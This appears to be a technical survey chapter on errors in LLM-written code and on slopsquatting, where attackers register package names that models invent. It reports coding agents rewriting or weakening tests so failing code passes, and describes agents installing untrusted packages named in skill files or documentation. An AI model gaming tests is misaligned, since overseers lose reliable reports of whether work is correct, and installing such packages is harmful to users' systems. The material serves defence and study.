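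An incomplete constraint can substantially reduce the number of correct programs a model writes. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied type rules during generation in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and reported that they cut compilation errors by more than half and led to more correct programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the test on the same six models and got fewer correct programs with the constraint than without it in nearly every setting. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of short tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

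The type rules rejected some valid programs, including any that call a function defined later in the file. The model then had to continue with code to which it assigned low probability, and sometimes it never finished the program. Unfinished programs account for only about a third of Qwen's ten-point drop, so the constraint must also have made many finished programs worse. When Biagiola and colleagues instead used a complete set of syntax rules, the constraint raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

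Imports are the best place to start because a complete list of installed packages is much easier to make than a complete model of a type system.

### Asking another model

A second model can read the code and judge whether it will work. In the GPT-4 results above, o3-mini had the highest precision of the four checks on every benchmark but missed more than half of the failing programs. It was worse at spotting library errors, with a recall of 0.08 to 0.26 on GPT-4's programs.

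Newer judges do better. Erfanian and colleagues showed eight models the real and false versions of each DELULU completion separately. A model got credit only if it accepted the real version and rejected the false one, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | All types (%) | Imports (%) | Undefined variables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92.1 | 83.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
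| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 48.7 | 58.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus accepted 98.2% of the real completions and rejected 93.8% of the false ones. If 100 of every 1,000 calls were invalid, it would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the 900 valid calls. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because the benchmark favours cases that had misled other judges.

Five of the eight judges, including the two best, did worst on imports, but a lookup in the installed environment can answer most questions about imports without a model. A judge is more useful for deciding whether an existing function suits the task, as with `crop`, but neither study tested judges on this.

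### Running the program

Execution settles whether a call works, but only for the lines that run. It can also settle whether the function was the right one, if a test checks the result closely enough:

```python
def test_halve_width():
    im = Image.new("RGB", (800, 600), "red")
    im.paste("blue", (400, 0, 800, 600))
    out = halve_width(im)
    assert out.size == (400, 600)
    assert out.getpixel((300, 300)) == (0, 0, 255)
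```

The test picture is red on the left and blue on the right. `thumbnail` fails the size check, while `crop` passes it but fails the last check because it cuts off the blue half.

Agents often write weaker tests than this. In *FeatureArc*, 45% of the stages in which an agent's own tests targeted every requirement still failed the hidden tests. Agents also did not notice mistakes from earlier stages in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed a mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so finding errors was a bigger obstacle than fixing them.

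### What repair achieves

Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave o3-mini failing programs to repair, with or without Pyright's report. The table shows the effect on GPT-4's programs, in percent.

| Benchmark | Ran: before | Ran: o3-mini alone | Ran: with Pyright | Correct: before | Correct: o3-mini alone | Correct: with Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 76.8 | 85.3 | 82.1 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 |
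| ODEX | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 79.6 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 46.1 |

On DS-1000, repair made another 8.5% of the programs run but only another 1.6% correct, so most of the newly running programs gave a wrong answer instead of stopping with an error. Pyright's reports added almost nothing. The experiment also slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because the researchers sent only failed programs for repair. In practice, a checker with many false alarms would also send working programs, and the repair could break them.

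Giving a model current documentation seems to help more than giving it a checker's report. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that identifies the libraries a task needs, retrieves their documentation, writes the program, and then checks and corrects it. On 300 tasks with fast-changing frameworks, it reduced GPT-5's library problems from 168 to 104 and Llama 3's from 339 to 176. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system left 114 problems, compared with 177 without the documentation and 149 without the agent that checks the code.

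The "correctness" rate, which rose from 81% to 85% for GPT-5, is the share of files that compile, so it doesn't show whether the programs worked as intended. The system also installs missing packages automatically, which is risky if a package name is wrong.

Models can fail to fix wrong imports even after several attempts. Kitsios and colleagues examined 58 Java import errors that remained after three rounds of repair. In 23 cases the model replaced one invalid import with another, in nine it repeated the same one, and in nine it fixed only some of the invalid imports. In the other 17, the conversation grew too long for the model's context.

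Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type that has no such method. After several more invented fixes, ChatGPT returned to a version with the original problem. An error message identifies the wrong name but doesn't provide the right one, so a harness should give the model the list of valid names before its second attempt.

### Repairs that hide the error

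A model that has to make an error disappear can also change the test that detects it. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a case from pyflwdir, a library for river data. A test expected a clear `ValueError` when the caller left out required inputs. The code contained a check for this, but when the test ran, the program instead stopped later with a `TypeError`, after trying to subtract `None` from `None`. The agent rewrote the test to expect the `TypeError`. The test then passed, but the fault remained, and the test would now fail if someone fixed it.

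*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found the same habit in tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program. A good test checks that the code calls the mock correctly. Problems with these checks made up 66.7% of the faults in Java tests and 81.5% in Python tests written by three DeepSeek-powered agents, which often left the checks out. When DeepSeek wrote tests without running them, most of its faults were in the responses it set the mocks to return. The agents had evidently learned from failed runs that a test with fewer checks passes more easily.

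A harness can prevent much of this by keeping existing tests read-only during a repair, or by requiring a person to approve any change to them.

Error handling in the program itself can also hide a bad import. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) includes a task based on dynaconf, a library that loads settings. In simplified form, the faulty code looked like this:

```python
try:
    settings = import_module(filename)
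except ImportError:
    settings = load_by_file_name(filename)
```

The second attempt, which loads the file another way, is meant for settings that Python can't find as a module. But Python also raises an `ImportError` when the module exists and one of its own imports fails, and the second attempt then hides the real fault. The task's solution catches only `ModuleNotFoundError`, the narrower error for a missing module. Python raises that error too if the settings module imports a package that isn't installed, so the program should also compare the missing name in the error with the module it was trying to load.

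## Preventing the installation of invented packages

When a program stops because a module is missing, a coding agent may run `pip install` with the missing name. If the model invented that name and nobody has registered it, the installation fails harmlessly. But anyone can publish on PyPI or npm. If someone has published malicious code under the invented name, the command installs it, and the code runs with whatever access the agent has.

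Researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It resembles typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for people to mistype the name, but here the model makes the mistake. Calling an invented function in a real library usually stops the program, so somebody notices, whereas installing a malicious package can appear to fix the problem.

### How often models invent packages

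Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues published the first large measurement of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Articles still cite the average over all 16 models, 19.7%, as "nearly one in five", but it mostly reflects open models that are now old.

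In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same set of about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, checks every package name against the live registries. A name counts as invented if it didn't exist when the model wrote it, even if somebody has registered it since.

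| Model | Invented, of all package mentions (%) | Python only (%) | JavaScript only (%) | Answers with an invented package (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

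DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no worse than the others, but small open models still do worse. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in four programming languages. Between 16.1% and 47.9% of the recommended packages didn't exist, depending on the model.

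The five models Churilov tested, which come from four companies, all invented the same 104 package names. Any of these names could in principle cause trouble for users of all four companies' models. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name. Just over half are one character away from the name of a real package. Outsiders can't register four of them, which are in a part of npm that belongs to an organisation, and PyPI's rules block some of the others.

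The study covers models that answered from memory, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Agents that can look things up may do much better. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) reviewed a month of install commands proposed by one developer's coding agents and found 34 different package names. Only one was missing from the registry, and it was the developer's own unpublished package. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that developers using current agents for ordinary work don't encounter invented packages every day.

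### Correct imports counted as inventions

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported higher figures, which the new ones replace: 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, and 127 names invented by all five models. The largest correction accounts for the difference between import names and package names.

The study collects names from both install commands and import statements. Earlier versions looked up all of them in a list of packages, which could flag correct code because some packages are imported under a different name. For example, programs import the image library OpenCV as `cv2`, but its package is called `opencv-python`. Version 4 uses a table that links about 1,157 common import names to their packages. If a name appears only in import statements and the table links it to a real package, it no longer counts as an invention. If a model also used the name in an install command, it still counts,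 because the installer would fetch whatever is registered under exactly that name.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 removed included 189 correct import names, 51 packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list, and 44 names that no registry would accept. The list of names shared by all five models also lost 26 correct import names.

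The correction makes it harder to compare the new rates with those from 2024. The earlier versions followed Spracklen and colleagues' method more closely, so the 2024 rates probably also count some correct imports as invented. Under the old method, the newer models range from 4.6% to 6.1%, which shows little sign of progress from the 5.2% average for commercial models two years earlier.

Djire and colleagues found a related error in other evaluations, which counted modules that come with Python, such as `math`, as inventions because they aren't on PyPI. This raised the apparent rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov's candidates included no such modules, so this second correction doesn't lower those figures further.

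### How often somebody registers an invented name

The list of names that all five models invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed public for about six months, which let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. By November, people had registered 1 of the 104 names on the corrected list (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names (1.1%).

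This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. In the main comparison, the counts were 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. With groups of that size, the study could reliably have detected only a rise from about 1% to at least 10.5%. The archived copy of the list also had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it.

Of the 25 registrations, one contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty placeholders. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers protecting the names or to developers who liked them.

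If registered names come up as often as other invented ones, about one package mention in 2,000 would point to a name that somebody had registered in those six months, and only some of those packages would be malicious. The risk for a single answer is small, but it adds up because agents write so many. The estimate leaves out older malware. Before the experiment, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

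### Cases from 2026

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, to a batch of 47 model-written skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The name combines those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Developers copied the files into other projects, mostly without changes, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. The files included instructions to run the package with `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package if necessary and then executes it.

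Eriksen registered the name in January as a harmless placeholder. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automatic copying and scanning, and continued to get one to four a day after that. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but downloads by people or late scanners would be counted in the same way.

In another case, no model is known to have invented the names. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on documentation that companies publish for AI agents to read. Of 8,265 such files, 120 pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Security researchers registered a few of the names and published test packages that only contacted the researchers' server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company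 had run one. A few dozen more machines followed, and according to the records, agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved.

This is better evidence than the download counts, because the researchers could see which programs started the installation. It also means retrieval from official documentation isn't a complete defence, since the documentation can contain an invented name.

The same weakness affects the add-on skills that personal AI assistants install from a marketplace. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit invented names for these skills.

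### When the request contains a made-up name

A user may misremember a package's name or copy a wrong one from a web page. Djire and colleagues tested this by telling models to install and use packages that don't exist. Language models had invented these names earlier, including near-misses of real names and names taken from another language's registry.

The share of invented packages rose by 20.6 to 58.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B, one of the better models on ordinary requests, rose from 18.4% to 76.4%. The results don't separate users' misspellings from wholly fictitious names, so they don't show whether misspellings are less harmful.

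*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a milder result for Llama 3.1 8B. In ten requests that each named a fictitious package, the model used the exact name once, wrote a similar name three times, and switched to real packages in the other six. In Djire and colleagues' test, 71.4% of the Python packages from a Llama 3.1 model of the same size didn't exist. Ten requests are too few to be conclusive, and the two studies worded their requests differently. Neither study included a large current model. Until one does, a user who isn't sure of a package's name would do better to describe the task without naming a package.

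### Checking that the package exists

Looking up a package before installing it, the usual advice, adds less protection by itself than it seems to, because the installer fails anyway if the name isn't registered. A lookup in November would have rejected all but 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov followed, but those 25 were the only ones an installer could have fetched.

Looking up a package name is more useful when the model writes it than when somebody installs the package. An early lookup would have kept `react-codeshift` out of the skill files, and so out of 237 repositories, where the name could have stayed until an attacker registered it. The harness should therefore check names in documentation, instruction files and dependency lists as well as in commands.

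The lookup also raises false alarms. For example, the Ember web framework has modules that are valid in code but have no separate entry on npm.

A more serious problem is a package that exists but is the wrong one. In Schipper's example, the right package for extracting tables from PDF files is `tabula-py`. The command `pip install tabula` also succeeds, but it installs an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last released in 2012. Similarly, a user who wants `haystack-ai`, a framework for building applications on language models, could end up with `haystack`, which searches a running program's memory. In both cases the short name is the correct import name for the library the user wants, so an agent that copies the name from an import statement into an install command gets the wrong package. A table that maps import names to packages, like the one in Churilov's study, prevents this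 for common libraries.

### Looking at the package's record

Raj and Sahu add a second check for package names that exist. Their program looks at ten features of a package, including the form of its name, its similarity to popular packages, the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. They ran it on code from two Llama models. Half of the 179 names it flagged as inventions were already on PyPI, so Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would miss half of the problem.

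That figure is probably much too high. Their program reads names from import statements, and it checks its table of import names only when PyPI has no package by that name. Six names (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) account for 54 of the 90 flagged names that exist. Apart from the capitals in `PIL`, all six are the correct import names of well-known libraries. The program may therefore have counted many correct imports as inventions, the same mistake that inflated the figures in earlier versions of Churilov's study.

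It is also unclear how well the check recognises bad packages. Its scores were high, but the test data contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model. The trained program relied mostly on two features, the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, and a one-line rule did just as well. The rule flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. But PyPI usually doesn't reveal maintainers to outside programs, so in practice the result may depend on the link alone, and the rule could flag legitimate packages that lack one. An attacker might also get past the rule by adding a link, but Raj and Sahu didn't test this.

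They suggest using the date of the first upload, but didn't test that either. Refusing packages less than, say, a month old would give the registries time to find malware. It would also delay some legitimate new packages, and a patient attacker could wait. Age doesn't indicate whether a package is the right one, as the 2012 release of `tabula` shows.

Switching to a second model isn't a reliable safeguard. When Llama 3.1 8B kept producing flagged names, Raj and Sahu passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which produced code without flagged names in only 14 of 85 cases. They recommend using a model from a different family instead. This should help with some names, but not with the 104 that models from four companies all invented.

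### Restricting the model to real names

Constrained decoding, which Kitsios and colleagues used to prevent invalid imports, can also prevent invented names in install commands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, do this in three steps:

1. Before use, a program compiles all 706,618 package names on PyPI into an automaton, a structure that keeps track of which characters can come next in a valid name.
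2. While the model writes, a parser watches for `pip install` inside a block of code. Everywhere else the model writes freely.
3. After `pip install`, the system masks the model's probabilities, as Kitsios and colleagues do for imports, so that the model can write only listed names.

In tests on five small models from 2023 and 2024, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The method reduced this to zero, as its design guarantees. Asking the models to check their own answers instead left 2.0% to 7.6% invented, and adding retrieved package names to the prompt left 3.3% to 5.9%.

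The method is fast because the system builds the automaton once, in about four seconds, and then reuses it. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7% to 28%. The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the method has no side effects, because those tasks don't require installing anything, so the constraint shouldn't activate. By contrast, training DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on examples without invented packages cut its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% in another test, but lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

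A package on the list can still be the wrong one. Both `tabula` and `tabula-py` are on it, and so is any malicious package that was on PyPI when the developer made the list. When the system blocks an invented name, the model has to write another name from the list, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often that was the package the user needed. In theory, an installation that would have failed harmlessly could instead install the wrong package.

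The tested version also checks only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not dependency files or commands that an agent copies from a skill file into a script. It needs the model's token probabilities, which users of closed models lack.

### Other ways of decoding

Djire and colleagues compared methods that influence the model's choice without restricting it to a list. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In self-refinement, the model reviews and revises its own answer up to five times. Nudging uses tokens from a second model when the first model's confidence is low. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a stronger model gives a higher probability than a weaker model does. DoLa makes a similar comparison between the late and early layers of a single model, and an "active" variant does so only where the model's uncertainty is high. The researchers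 also tested retrieval, which adds five entries from the registry to the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that don't exist, averaged over the eight small models and calculated from the study's detailed results. The last two columns cover Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

| Method | Python | JavaScript | All four languages | All four, with a made-up name in the request |
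|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 22.2 | 23.4 | 29.7 | 73.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 74.7 |
| Self-refinement | 19.0 | 18.1 | 25.6 | 59.9 |
| Nudging | 18.9 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 73.8 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 74.8 |
| DoLa, active variant | 27.6 | 29.3 | 33.8 | 81.1 |
| DoLa | 32.3 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 84.9 |
| Retrieval | 11.5 | 36.1 | 18.1 | 59.3 |

Retrieval did best overall, beating ordinary sampling in 24 of 32 combinations of model and language. Seven of the eight exceptions were in JavaScript, where retrieval made the average much worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the cause was the npm index or the way they searched it. The requests also suited retrieval, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one from the registry's description of a popular package. Real users' requests would probably match those descriptions less closely.

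DoLa's poor average comes mostly from the two DeepSeek models, which produced invented names 54% to 91% of the time when using it. On some of the other models, it did better than ordinary sampling. A decoding method that works on one model may therefore not work on another. Greedy decoding is the safest of these changes. It needs no extra computation, it lowered the average rate by four points, and its recommendations were the most relevant to the task among the methods scored for relevance.

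Greedy decoding and other methods that only adjust token probabilities don't help when the request contains a made-up package name. The model is likely to repeat a name that appears in the prompt, and these methods don't check names against a registry. Retrieval and self-refinement helped, but more than half of the packages were still invented.

### Allowed lists and approval

An allowed list of packages the team has already chosen can exclude malicious packages and real but wrong ones such as `tabula`, which a list of everything on PyPI would include. Liu and colleagues mention that their constraint would accept such a list, but they didn't test one. The team should also enforce the list at installation, for example by connecting the installer to a private registry that holds only approved packages. The check then applies to package names from any source, including a company's own documentation.

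The drawback is that somebody has to extend the list when a project needs a new package, though this may not happen often. In Twist and Zhang's study, only 1.3% of the changes proposed by coding agents added a new dependency. A team could let an agent install what the project already uses and require a person's approval for anything else, without many interruptions.

Asking a person to approve an installation works only if the request gives them enough information to judge the package. `npx` asks before it downloads a package, but it shows little more than the name, and Eriksen expects most people and agents simply to accept. In *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose company rules required a manual check of a package recommended by an agent. The package was malicious and had an invented name. The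 engineer stopped after seeing that its code repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. This is a second-hand account on a company blog, but it illustrates why an approval request should include details such as the repository's age and download count.

The harness can automatically collect the package's description, first release date and download count, along with any popular package that has a similar name. It should also link to the library's own website or repository, so the person can confirm which package the library's developers publish. For `tabula`, the person could spot the mistake from the description alone.

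Even a careful person will sometimes approve a bad package, so the agent should install and first run anything new in an isolated environment with no passwords and no access to the company's network. The test packages in the documentation case could report back because the agents had run them on machines with open internet connections.
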